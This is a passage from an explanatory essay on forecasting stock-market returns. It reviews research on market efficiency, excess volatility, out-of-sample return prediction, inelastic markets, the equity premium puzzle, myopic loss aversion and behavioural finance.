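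New investors also slow selection. If 3% of all wealth passes to new owners each year through saving and inheritance, half of it changes hands in about 23 years, which is not much longer than the 18 years it takes to halve the relative wealth of someone with a 5-point error. If the new owners make the same mistakes as the old ones, selection never finishes. Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) also model how investment ideas pass from one person to another. A bad idea could gain followers this way while its existing followers lose money.

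The tendency of mistaken investors to lose wealth gives almost no support to the forecast that shares will beat bonds by three points a year. Suppose investors have logarithmic utility, and half of all wealth belongs to people who overestimate the return on shares by 5 points. The premium of shares over bonds starts 2.5 points lower than it would be if everyone were right. After ten years the optimists typically still own about 40% of the wealth, and the premium is still 2 points too low. If shares happen to do well in those ten years, the optimists will own more than half, and the error in the price will have grown.

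## Testing a forecast for the stock market as a whole

When investors make independent errors, most of those errors cancel out in their total demand. But combining companies into an index averages out the news about each one while keeping any optimism or fear that affects them all. The index's price can therefore be a worse guide to future dividends than the price of a single share.

### Samuelson's dictum

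Paul Samuelson held that markets price single shares well relative to one another, while the market as a whole drifts above and below its fundamental value in long waves. *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market* (Jung and Shiller, 2002) quotes a letter in which he contrasts "considerable micro efficiency" with "considerable macro inefficiency". The reason given is that arbitrage tends to remove errors in the prices of single shares but is much weaker for the whole market, which has no close substitute.

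### The dividend model

To test the dictum, a researcher needs some measure of fundamental value. The simplest model assumes that investors require a return *r* every year (the discount rate) and that dividends grow at a rate *g* for ever. If next year's dividend is *D*, the price is

$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

because each term is (1+*g*)/(1+*r*) times the one before. Rearranging gives

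$$\frac{D}{P} = r - g$$

The left side is the dividend yield. If investors require 7% and expect dividends to grow by 4%, the yield is 3%, and a share that will pay $3 next year costs $100. If they expect growth of 5%, the yield is 2% and the same share costs $150.

The formula also gives a quick check on a forecast that shares will return 7% a year. If the dividend yield is 1.5%, dividends have to grow by 5.5% a year. If they grow by only 4.5%, the price has to rise about 10% more than dividends over the next ten years, and the forecaster should explain why it would.

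### Jung and Shiller's test

If required returns don't change, a low dividend yield should predict fast dividend growth. Jung and Shiller tested this on the 49 American companies with complete records from 1926 to 2001 in a standard database of share prices. For each company, they estimated how much later dividend growth changed with each extra point of yield. If required returns are constant, this coefficient should be about −1. They repeated the test on an equally weighted portfolio of the same companies.

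| Years of later dividend growth | Average coefficient for the 49 companies | Coefficient for their portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.44 | +0.34 |
| 15 | −0.50 | +0.32 |
| 20 | −0.49 | +0.46 |
| 25 | −0.50 | +0.70 |

Over ten years, the coefficient had the right sign for 42 of the 49 companies and was statistically significant in 20 cases. For the portfolio, the sign was wrong, and high yields came, if anything, before slightly faster dividend growth.

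A simple calculation shows how a forecast can work less well for a portfolio than for the companies in it. Suppose companies' growth prospects vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a mood shared by all investors moves every yield up or down by about 0.5 points. Prospects then account for 94% of the variation in one company's yield, and the coefficient should be about −0.94. Averaging across a portfolio of 49 companies reduces the standard deviation of prospects to about 0.3 points but leaves the effect of mood at 0.5. Prospects now account for only 25% of the variation in the portfolio's yield, and the coefficient should be about −0.25. This doesn't explain why the coefficient in the test was positive, but the test's 66 ten-year periods overlap so much that they contain fewer than eight separate decades. The portfolio result is therefore good evidence against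 a coefficient of −1 but weak evidence that the true coefficient is above zero.

Companies that survive for 76 years may be unusual. Jung and Shiller acknowledge this but see no obvious reason why survival should affect whether yields predict dividends. They also found similar results for 125 companies with records from 1946 to 2001. Leaving out failed companies may even have weakened the result for single shares, because a failing company often has a high yield just before its dividend disappears.

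A better criticism is that much of the success came from dividends that fell sharply. In 1931, Schlumberger's share price had dropped so far that its dividend yield was about 40%, and the next year it paid nothing. Investors had expected the cut, but a disaster that is already under way is fairly easy to predict. Still, when Jung and Shiller excluded companies that paid no dividend or yielded more than 6.4%, the coefficient over 25 years was −0.48.

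### Prices that move more than dividends

Two decades earlier, Shiller (1981) had compared the volatility of stock prices with that of the dividends that followed, in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* If a price is the best available forecast of the value of later dividends, it should vary less than that value does. Suppose a share's later dividends will be worth either $80 or $120, with equal probability. A forecaster who knows only these odds will always say $100, and one who knows the outcome will say $80 or $120. If a forecaster's estimates swing between $60 and $140, she is reacting to something other than dividends.

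In symbols, the actual worth *P*\* equals the price *P* plus a forecast error. A good forecaster's errors are unrelated to her forecasts, so

$$\text{variance}(P^*) = \text{variance}(P) + \text{variance}(\text{error})$$

and the variance of *P* can't be larger than that of *P*\*. Shiller found that real prices varied far more than this allows. Between 1880 and 1991, the S&P index was at times more than double the value that later dividends justified, and at times less than half of it. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, found that the excess was smaller from 1963 to 2018 but still large.

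Critics raised two statistical problems with Shiller's method. Flavin, in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, showed that in small samples such tests are biased, often severely, towards finding too much volatility. The value of later dividends is an average over many years, so it changes slowly, and even a century of data contains few independent swings. This bias seems too small to explain all the excess volatility Shiller found in share prices.

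The other, more serious problem is that Shiller assumed dividends return to a steady trend. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton objected that they may not. If the $3 dividend on the $100 share drops to $2 for one year and then recovers, the share should lose about $1 of its value, but if the drop is permanent, it should lose $33. A researcher who assumes that every drop is temporary will mistake a sensible reaction for panic. Quaye, Tunaru and Voukelatos, in *MIDAS and Dividend Growth Predictability*, found that tests allowing for permanent changes consistently fail to reject market efficiency across a large sample of international markets. About seven years after Shiller's article, Kenneth West reviewed the debate and found little direct evidence that fads caused the extra volatility.

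### When required returns change

Even if prices move more than dividends alone can justify, investors may be behaving sensibly, because the return they require can change. In the dividend model with 4% growth, a fall in the required return from 7% to 6% raises the price from $100 to $150 without any change in dividends.

Investors have good reason to change the return they require when risk changes. In the market where γ = 3 and shares make up 60% of wealth, a rise in volatility from 18% to 25% raises the premium from 5.8% to 11.3%. People who have just lost income in a recession may also become less willing to bear risk.

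Changes in the required return can explain very large price swings only if they last. The price of the $100 share halves if the required return rises from 7% to 10% permanently, to about 12% for twenty years, or to about 24% for five years. A rise to 10% for a generation seems possible, but it is hard to believe that investors would demand 24% a year for five years.

A researcher can't tell from prices and dividends alone whether high prices come from low required returns or from mistaken optimism. Suppose prices are high and dividends then grow no faster than usual, so returns are poor. Investors may have been too optimistic about dividends, or they may have expected low returns and accepted them. The prices and dividends are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as surveys of what investors expected.

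More of the usual tests won't settle the question, because they can miss the large errors that Summers described. Studies of how prices react to news have the same weakness. A price with a large, slowly fading error still responds immediately to real news, so a quick reaction to an announcement is no evidence that the price was right beforehand. In the example with typical errors of 28%, three quarters of the variation in monthly returns comes from errors rather than news.

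High prices relative to dividends are a reason to expect lower returns over the next ten years, whether the cause is excessive optimism or safer shares. The cause matters more to an investor deciding whether to sell. She has reason to sell if other people are too optimistic, but not if shares have become safer and she is as cautious as everyone else.

### Forecasting returns with only the information available

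If yields don't predict the market's dividends, they should predict its returns. Several studies in the 1980s found that they did, but these studies fitted the relationship using data from the whole period, which an investor at the time wouldn't have had. In 2008, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested popular predictors using only the data available at each date. Forecasts based on these predictors were almost always less accurate than simply assuming that the next return would equal the average of all past returns.

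Researchers usually measure the difference with an out-of-sample R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of (actual return} - \text{forecast)}^2}{\text{sum of (actual return} - \text{historical average)}^2}$$

A positive number means that the predictor beat the average, and a negative one means that it did worse.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that Goyal and Welch had assumed too naive an investor. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the relationship estimated from earlier data had the wrong sign, so the method predicted that shares would do worse than safe assets. A sensible investor would have ignored that forecast. Campbell and Thompson therefore set a coefficient to zero when its sign contradicted theory and replaced any negative forecast of the premium with zero.

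These two rules never made the forecasts worse and usually improved them. With both rules, forecasts based on ten-year average earnings divided by the share price had an R-squared of 0.43% for monthly returns and 7.9% for annual returns.

Campbell and Thompson did better still with monthly returns when they took the coefficients for such ratios from the dividend model instead of estimating them. Dividends can grow because companies reinvest the profits they don't pay out, so the forecast is

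$$\text{return} = \text{dividend yield} + (1 - \text{share of profits paid out}) \times \text{return on equity}$$

where the return on equity is what companies earn on their shareholders' money after inflation. With a yield of 2%, half of profits paid out and a return on equity of 8%, the forecast is 2% + 0.5 × 8%, or 6% a year after inflation. A forecast made this way can be biased, but it doesn't depend on a coefficient estimated from a few decades of volatile returns.

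In their reply, Campbell and Thompson argue more persuasively for the method than for the profits. They chose their rules after seeing the history, and Gordon didn't publish the growth formula until 1962, halfway through the test period. The valuation ratios also did best between 1927 and 1956 and worst after 1980.

### What an R-squared of 1% is worth

An R-squared of 1% a month sounds useless. It means a correlation of 0.1 between forecasts and returns, so a forecaster would correctly say whether a month will be above or below average only about 53% of the time. But it can still be valuable to an investor who uses it every month. Campbell and Thompson show that it raises her average return by

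$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \times \frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \times (1 + S^2)$$

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio, the risk premium divided by volatility. For American shares since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108.

With γ = 3, an investor who ignores the forecast earns about 4.7% a year more than the safe return. If she uses it, she earns about 8.8%, a gain of 4.1 points. Roughly half of that gain only compensates her for taking more risk, so the forecast is worth about 2% of her savings a year. In practice she would get less, because she would sometimes have to borrow heavily and would pay to trade. When Campbell and Thompson let investors borrow no more than half their wealth and banned short selling, their predictors were commonly worth about half a percent a year before trading costs.

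The same formula can be used to spot exaggerated claims. A monthly R-squared of 10% would raise this investor's expected return by about 45 percentage points a year. Campbell and Thompson call such results "too profitable to believe", and they are a reason to suspect an error.

### More recent predictors

Most newer predictors have performed poorly, as the older ones did. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer variables and the original 17 on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer worked even when fitted to the whole period. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample. In a table they published with an earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, the market's dividend yield has a monthly R-squared of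 −0.12%.

UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest* reports that only five of the 46 predictors forecast returns at a statistically significant level in data to 2020, and none did significantly better than simply holding shares. If all 46 were worthless and each had a 5% chance of appearing significant, we would expect two or three to do so by luck. One of the five, based on aggressive corporate accounting, owed most of its success to the crash of 2000 to 2002.

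More complicated models haven't clearly solved the problem. In 2024, Bryan Kelly and colleagues reported that machine-learning models with thousands of variables could time the market, and that larger models did better. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built models of this kind with up to 12,000 variables, and none beat the historical average. The models include a penalty that shrinks each variable's influence. When the penalty is large, even a model with thousands of variables can make nearly the same forecast as the average. Models trained on real economic data also did not significantly outperform models trained on data scrambled to remove any useful signal.

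One exception is *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026), which uses differences between stocks in how lopsided their returns are, and reports forecasts significantly better than the historical average in all but one test. This could be a real discovery, but many earlier predictors also looked good when first published, so the best test will be how well it forecasts returns after 2026.

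A single decade can't show whether a ten-year forecast was sensible. Suppose shares are expected to return three percentage points a year more than bonds, which have a fixed return. With 18% annual volatility, the average annual return on shares over ten years has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so bonds will still beat shares in about 30% of decades.

### How money flowing into shares moves the market

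*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) offers another reason why the whole market may drift. It estimates that when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, the stock market's total value rises by about $5. The paper calls this the inelastic markets hypothesis because investors as a group barely reduce their holdings when prices rise.

For example, suppose one fund owns all the shares in a market and must keep 80% of its money in shares. It has $80 in shares and $20 in bonds.

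1. Investors move $1 from a bond fund into this fund, which tries to spend 80 cents of it on shares. That is 1% of the market.
2. Nobody else has shares to sell, so the price rises. This makes the fund's holding more valuable, but it also makes the fund larger, so it wants still more shares.
3. The buying stops when shares are 80% of the fund again. It has $21 in bonds, so the shares must be worth $84.

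Investors trying to buy 1% of the market have raised its value by 5%. The higher price lasts until investors withdraw money, even though nobody has learned anything about future dividends.

To estimate the effect from real data, Gabaix and Koijen had to separate purchases that moved prices from purchases that responded to prices or to general news. They took the changes in the holdings of large institutions and sectors, removed the part that many of them shared, and measured how prices reacted to the rest.

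The effect is larger for the whole market than for a single stock because single stocks have better substitutes. An investor can sell Google and buy Microsoft, but to reduce her overall holding of shares she has to move into something different, such as bonds, and many funds' rules prevent this. Hedge funds could make this switch, but they hold less than 5% of the market and tend to sell in bad times. For a single stock, Gabaix and Koijen cite estimates that imply a price rise of about 1% when investors try to buy 1% of the shares. Chaudhry (2026), in a discussion of *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, puts the rise at about 2%.

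A study by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon, described in Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile*, also supports the idea that flows matter. They found that the market rose more on days when companies paid out large dividends, as investors put the cash back into shares. Companies announce these payments in advance, so they aren't news. The study is therefore good evidence that buying alone can move prices, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 5.

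### The latest criticism

Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* that economists have misread investors' weak response to price changes. An investor cares about what she can sell a share for later, as well as what it costs today. Suppose the central bank promises to keep a share's price 1% higher for a year than it would otherwise be. The share costs 1% more, but she can also sell it for 1% more, so she has no reason to change her holding until just before the support ends, when she would sell eagerly. An economist who looked only at her holdings before then would wrongly conclude that she ignores prices.

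If investors can trade daily and a price change lasts two years on average, this error makes the usual method's estimate of their response only 1/730 of the true value. Van Binsbergen and colleagues show the problem in real data, but mainly for a well-known method of studying single stocks. Gabaix and Koijen's estimate for the whole market uses a different method, so its error may be much smaller.

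The criticism also applies more to the explanation than to the movement in prices. Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that a permanent shift of money can raise the market's value by about twice the amount shifted, or more, even if every investor responds quickly and sensibly. The simple market with γ = 3, a 60% holding and a 3% dividend yield gives a similar answer. If everyone permanently wants to hold one more percentage point of their wealth in shares, which is 1.7% of the market, the price has to rise by about 1.8%. Francesca Bastianello suggests that responses may also be weak because investors treat a price rise as a sign that others have good news, and so are slow to sell.

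A forecaster should therefore treat 5 as the top of a range. Van Binsbergen and colleagues report that published estimates range from 1.5 to 5, and they object to using any single number because the effect depends on how long investors expect the new demand to last.

The range of multipliers is wide enough to change a forecast. Suppose everyone behaves like Vanguard's clients, who held 67.5% of their savings in stocks and added 1.2 points for each extra point of return they expected. If they all come to expect one more point of return, they will try to buy 1.8% more shares. That would raise the market by about 3% with a multiplier of 1.5 and by about 9% with a multiplier of 5, although no single client's portfolio would change much. If the optimism faded over the next ten years, reversing the rise would take 0.3 to 0.9 points a year off the return on shares. Gabaix and Koijen leave the causes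 of these flows to later research, so a forecaster who uses their multiplier still has to predict the flows.

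## Judging whether a psychological model forecasts markets better

Psychological economics offers possible causes for the flows of money that move share prices, such as loss aversion and over-optimism. But anyone who already knows how prices moved can nearly always find a bias that fits. A psychological model is worth using in a forecast if its parameters come from outside the market data, for example from experiments or surveys, and if it predicts something the standard model misses. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, measured in students who priced gambles, meets the first condition, but a "market mood" inferred from high share prices does not.

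### The equity premium puzzle

The standard model's best-known failure is in explaining the average return on shares. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, found that American shares returned 6.98% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while safe short-term debt returned 0.80%. They then asked how large a premium utility-maximising investors would have demanded for holding shares.

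In their model, people care about what they consume, and shares are risky because they pay badly when people have to cut back. If a share is a slice of everything the economy produces, the premium is roughly

$$\text{premium} \approx \gamma \times (\text{volatility of consumption growth})^2$$

Growth in consumption per person had a volatility of 3.57%, which is only 0.00127 when squared. The predicted premium is therefore 0.4% at γ = 3 and 1.3% at γ = 10, the highest value Mehra and Prescott allowed. Matching the actual premium of 6.18% requires a γ of about 48.

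Their full model did even worse, because it also had to match the low return on safe debt. People with a high γ who expect to be richer next year would rather spend now, so they save only if the interest rate is high. At γ = 2, the model's safe rate was already at least 3.7%. Among versions with a safe rate between 0% and 4%, the largest premium was 0.35%.

This seems to contradict the portfolio rule, which gave a premium of 5.8% with γ = 3. The rule assumes that households care about their wealth, which has a volatility of nearly 11% a year when 60% of it is in shares. A forecaster who uses the rule with γ = 3 is therefore assuming that people cut their spending in proportion to their portfolio losses, but spending varies only a third as much as wealth.

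In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) put the coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) required to explain the equity premium at over 30. They repeat a calculation in which someone with γ = 30, facing an even chance of living on $100,000 or $50,000, would accept $51,209 for certain instead. With γ = 3, she would want about $63,200.

The premium is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 2.7 to 9.7 points. In the ten-year periods Mehra and Prescott list, it ranged from 0.2 to 18.3. But even the bottom of the 95% range is far above 0.35, and forecasting that shares will beat safe assets by three points still requires a γ of about 24 under the simple formula. Mehra and Prescott suspected that the model left out some friction, such as people's inability to make certain contracts to share risk, and didn't blame psychology.

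### Checking a portfolio every year or every ten years

Benartzi and Thaler's answer is myopic loss aversion, the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking. If an investor saving for retirement in 30 years feels a gain or loss each time she opens a statement, she behaves like someone with a much shorter horizon.

Suppose shares are equally likely each year to finish 23% ahead of a safe asset or 13% behind it, which gives a 5% average premium and 18% volatility. An investor puts $100 in shares and weighs each dollar of loss 2.25 times as heavily as a dollar of gain. The example leaves out prospect theory's other features to keep the arithmetic simple.

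| | Checks every year | Checks every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being behind the safe asset | 50% | 38% |
| Average gain, counting losses as zero | $11.50 | $69.50 |
| Average loss, counting gains as zero | $6.50 | $6.60 |
| Loss after multiplying by 2.25 | $14.60 | $14.80 |
| Value of holding shares | −$3.10 | +$54.70 |
| Premium at which she would just accept shares | 6.9% | 1.8% |

Over ten years, good years offset bad ones. The average loss hardly changes while the average gain grows sixfold, so the same person with the same dislike of losses goes from refusing shares to wanting them.

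Benartzi and Thaler drew 10,000 returns for each checking period from American data for 1926 to 1990 and applied the full 1992 formulas of prospect theory. The actual premium of stocks over five-year bonds, 6.5%, is consistent with investors checking their portfolios once a year. The premium would fall to 4.65% if they checked every two years, 2.0% if they checked every ten years, and 1.4% if they checked every twenty.

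The theory only half meets the standard for a useful model. Its loss-aversion coefficient came from experiments, but Benartzi and Thaler chose the checking period that made investors indifferent between shares and bonds. That period was about a year, which they find plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest reports once a year. They then found that an investor who checks yearly would hold about 50% in shares, close to what many American university staff chose for their pensions. This match is encouraging, but it is less independent of that fitted period than it looks, because someone who is indifferent between all shares and all bonds will often prefer a mixture.

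The 50% figure also depends on the reference point. When the reference point was the safe return, prospect theory predicted that the household would hold no shares. Benartzi and Thaler measured gains and losses from a nominal return of zero, so interest on the bonds could cover a small loss on the shares.

Changes in the equity premium over time are a harder test of the model. Benartzi and Thaler cite Jeremy Siegel's finding that shares beat short-term government bonds by only 0.6 points a year between 1802 and 1870, against 5.9 points between 1926 and 1990. People presumably disliked losses just as much in the earlier period. Investors can also now check prices on their phones at any time, which under the model should have raised the premium, yet the forecasts from Vanguard and the Philadelphia Fed put it between roughly zero and three points.

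### Experiments on frequent checking

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters designed the standard experiment on myopic loss aversion in 1997. Over nine rounds, participants choose how much to stake on a bet that has a one-in-three chance of a 250% gain and otherwise loses the whole stake. Some choose and see results every round, and others do so only every third round. The second group usually stakes more, as myopic loss aversion predicts. Haigh and List (2002) expected professional futures and options traders from the Chicago Board of Trade to show a weaker effect than students, but the traders showed a stronger one.

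Few investments resemble that bet. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, came closer to real investing by giving each of 597 American adults $325 to divide among four real mutual funds for a year. They paid half of them to look at their returns weekly and half to look every six months. The less frequent viewers didn't hold significantly more in shares. The study was large enough to rule out increases of more than 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented returns.

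The first experiment ran through the crash of 2008, although nearly everyone made their first choices before the worst of it. Because of the crash, Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2013. They reproduced the effect with Gneezy and Potters's original bet, but it disappeared when they changed the payoffs to +25% and −10%. It also disappeared when participants had to wait weeks for the results of the original bet.

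Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, suspected that earlier studies had been too small to detect a weaker effect. With 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria, they found the effect in all six versions of their experiment, including one with the milder payoffs and compounding returns that Beshears and colleagues had used. In the most realistic version, students who chose and saw results less often invested 12 percentage points more. These results are good evidence that the effect doesn't require an all-or-nothing bet. But the median student finished in ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't test the finding that the effect vanishes when results take weeks to arrive.

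In most of these experiments, the group that saw results less often also made decisions less often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied these two frequencies separately in two large studies and found that the frequency of decisions caused the effect. This could explain the null result of Beshears and colleagues, whose participants could all change their portfolios whenever they liked.

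It doesn't fit the best-known field experiment, however. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied 151 professional currency traders who thought they were testing new software. All of them could trade at any time for two weeks, but some saw prices every second and others every four hours. Near the end, the traders who saw prices every second had 27.4% of their money in the risky fund, compared with 36.4% for the others. The researchers had designed the fund to rise on average, and one exceptional week took its average return to 236%, so the traders were learning about an asset unlike any index fund. The difference also emerged only in the last few days.

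The effect is therefore real in short experiments, but researchers dispute its cause. A forecaster shouldn't assume that clients will buy more shares if their fund sends fewer statements.

### Disasters and habits

Economists have also tried to explain the premium without loss aversion. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear a rare economic catastrophe, and Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 using the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that cuts both consumption and the value of shares by 40%, while safe debt keeps its value. The expected loss is 0.8% a year. For an investor with γ = 4, a dollar is worth 7.7 times as much after the disaster as before, so she needs an extra 0.8% × (7.7 − 1), or 5.4 points a year, to hold shares.

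That solves the puzzle with a sensible γ, but if the disaster cuts consumption and shares by only 20%, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the premium. Benartzi and Thaler object that the feared disaster would have to be far worse than the 1929 crash, which is already in the data, and would have to leave bonds unharmed. Hyperinflation, for example, would probably hurt bonds more than shares.

George Constantinides proposed another account in 1990, in which people care about how far their spending exceeds what they are used to. If a household spends $100 and its habit is $90, a fall of $5 removes half of the $10 surplus. A household with γ = 3 over that surplus acts as if its γ were 30. Benartzi and Thaler think this account is nearly right, since it makes reductions in spending especially painful, but they doubt that it describes the pension funds, endowments and very rich people who own most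 shares.

Mehra and Prescott reviewed two decades of such attempts in 2003 and concluded that no single model explained the data. The rational accounts have the same weakness as myopic loss aversion, because nobody can directly observe the size of a feared disaster or the level of a habit, and economists often choose these values to fit share prices.

### Differences between stocks

Comparing thousands of stocks gives a model many more chances to be wrong than one average premium does. Prospect theory predicts that people who overweight small probabilities should like stocks that resemble lottery tickets. Suppose two stocks have the same average return and the same 30% volatility. The first is equally likely to do 30 percentage points better or worse than its average. The second has a 10% chance of doing 90 points better and a 90% chance of doing 10 points worse. An investor whose preferences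 match the 1992 estimates, and who judges each stock on its own against a safe asset, needs a premium of about 14% to hold the first but less than 3% to hold the second. An investor who cares only about average and volatility would require the same premium for both.

In *Prospect Theory and Stock Returns*, Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang tested a simple version of this idea. They assumed that investors value a stock's past returns as prospect theory describes, and predicted that stocks with attractive past returns by this measure would become too expensive and then do badly. These stocks did go on to do badly, particularly among small companies, where inexperienced investors have more influence. The pattern was similar in a majority of 46 other national markets.

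Nicholas Barberis, Lawrence Jin and Baolian Wang published a more ambitious test in 2021. They took 23 known patterns in American stock returns and, for each, measured the volatility of the stocks involved, how lopsided their returns were, and whether their owners typically had gains or losses. They then used experimental estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting to calculate the average return that investors would require if they behaved as prospect theory describes.

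The model helped explain a majority of the 23 anomalies, including momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. Owners of recent winners have gains, which makes them cautious, so they require a higher return to keep holding. Owners of recent losers are willing to gamble, so they accept a lower return.

The same reasoning fails for value stocks, which are cheap relative to their companies' assets or earnings. Many have fallen for years, so the model predicts that their owners, who have losses, will accept low returns, but value stocks have historically earned high returns. The model also fails to explain why small companies' stocks have earned more than large companies' stocks. Benartzi and Thaler used prospect theory to explain that pattern in 1993 by assuming that investors judge a small stock alone but large stocks as a portfolio. Two models with nearly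 the same value function can therefore give different predictions about small companies' stocks, depending on what the researcher assumes investors compare.

Getting a majority of the 23 patterns right is not overwhelming evidence by itself, because random guesses about direction would get 11 or 12 right on average, and several of the patterns overlap. The stronger evidence is that one set of parameters from experiments produced predictions about size as well as direction. But all 23 patterns were already known, so the test shows that prospect theory can organise past returns, not whether it can predict new ones.

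### Expectations that follow past returns

Investors may misprice stocks because their expectations about returns are wrong, regardless of how they feel about losses. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of survey data from 1963 to 2011 on what American investors expected from the stock market. Investors expected higher returns after the market had risen and lower returns after it had fallen. When they were most optimistic, later returns tended to be poor. Vanguard clients' expectations also fell during the crash of March 2020.

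Expecting the recent past to continue is called extrapolation. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Shleifer have developed a related model in which people overreact to news. Good news about a company makes a bright future more likely, and people then exaggerate how likely it has become. In symbols,

$$\text{forecast} = \text{new rational forecast} + \theta \times (\text{new rational forecast} - \text{old rational forecast})$$

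where θ measures the overreaction. Take the $100 share from the dividend model, whose price assumes 4% growth. If news raises the rational growth forecast to 4.5%, the share is worth $120. With θ = 1, investors expect 5% growth and pay $150. When growth disappoints them, a fifth of that price disappears.

The model does well on the first condition for a useful forecast, because researchers can estimate θ from the errors in published forecasts without looking at share prices. It also predicts that earnings and returns should both disappoint where forecasters are most optimistic about growth. In a 2019 study, Bordalo and colleagues found that the stocks for which analysts forecast the fastest long-term growth returned about 3% a year over several decades, against about 15% for those with the slowest forecasts. They later found that forecasts for the S&P 500 companies as a whole also predicted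 analysts' errors and returns. On this account, overreaction could explain much of the market's excess volatility without any change in the return investors require.

Critics reply that survey answers may not measure what moves prices. John Cochrane has suggested that people asked what they "expect" may give more weight to outcomes that would hurt them. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of a 50% crash and otherwise expects a 12% gain, so her expected return is 5.8%. If she dreads the crash and doubles its weight to 20%, she will answer −0.4%. Her gloomy answer would then reflect fear of risk, and her beliefs could still be accurate. In 2021, Klaus Adam, Dmitry Matveev and Stefan Nagel tested whether such adjustments could reconcile investors' answers with rational forecasts, and rejected the idea.

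Two other replies are harder to dismiss. First, the people who answer surveys may not be the ones who set prices, and Vanguard's clients changed their holdings far less than their stated beliefs implied. Second, analysts can see a high price and report the growth that would justify it. Their optimism would then predict poor returns even if it hadn't caused the high price. Whether optimism caused the price matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, but there is still reason for caution because many predictors of market returns stopped working after publication.

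### Fama's objection

In 1998, Eugene Fama argued that behavioural finance had collected anomalies but had not replaced the theory of efficient markets. Studies found overreaction to some news and underreaction to other news about equally often, as would happen by chance in an efficient market. Many of the findings also shrank or disappeared when researchers measured returns differently. Fama thought that only a specific model that could itself be proved wrong should replace market efficiency.

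After a company announces good earnings, a forecaster who believes in underreaction predicts that the price will keep rising, and one who believes in overreaction predicts that it will fall back. If a forecaster can choose between these theories after seeing what the price does, she can explain either outcome without having forecast it.

Psychological economists have answered by building models that cover several patterns at once. In 1998, Barberis, Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model in which investors react too little to a single piece of news and too much to a long run of similar news. The 2021 test of prospect theory used one set of parameters for all 23 patterns. Bordalo and colleagues use one mechanism for single stocks and the whole market. Defenders of these models point out that Fama and Kenneth French added factors to their own models after the patterns appeared in the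 data.

These answers weaken the objection considerably but don't remove it. Prospect theory explains momentum but not the value effect. Overreaction is a more natural explanation of the value effect, but it has trouble with momentum. A forecaster with both models still has to decide which applies before she sees the result. *Behavioural Finance and Aggregate Market Behaviour*, a survey of the field, accepts that nobody had yet produced convincing evidence that psychology can be used to beat the market, though it argues that markets may be irrational in other ways.

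### The Chicago panels

In 2017, the University of Chicago asked two panels of leading economists whether psychology can predict important market outcomes that models of fully rational people miss. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Behavioral Economics*, 25 members of the American panel strongly agreed, 14 agreed, none disagreed, and three didn't answer. Chicago Booth reports that nobody on the European panel disagreed either, though some were uncertain or had no opinion.

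The vote supports psychological forecasts of share prices less than it seems to, because the question covered every kind of market. Oliver Hart's example was employment contracts, and Kenneth Judd's was the American practice of withholding income tax from wages. Robert Hall thought people do worse in isolated decisions, such as taking out a mortgage, than in ones they make often. Franklin Allen strongly agreed with the statement but thought it might be less true of financial markets, because so much money is at stake. Lubos Pastor was uncertain because he thought rational models can also explain most of the puzzles. Martin Hellwig asked the Kent Clark Center whether "fully rational" referred to how people optimise or to what they expect, which prospect theory and overreaction models respectively change.

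Daron Acemoglu agreed with the statement but added that research had focused on individuals and that the effect on markets "is not always clear". Anil Kashyap, who also agreed, said it was much harder to decide which effects matter consistently across settings, and warned of "lots of free parameters".

A forecast based on myopic loss aversion can depend heavily on one free parameter, how often investors evaluate their portfolios. In Benartzi and Thaler's calculations, investors who do so every five years would require a premium of 3.0%, while those who do so every two years would require 4.65%. A forecaster who predicts that shares will beat bonds by three points a year could cite the five-year figure as psychological support. But unless she has evidence of how often investors really evaluate their portfolios, she has only chosen the period that gives the answer she already had.

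## Forecasting how concentrated wealth becomes

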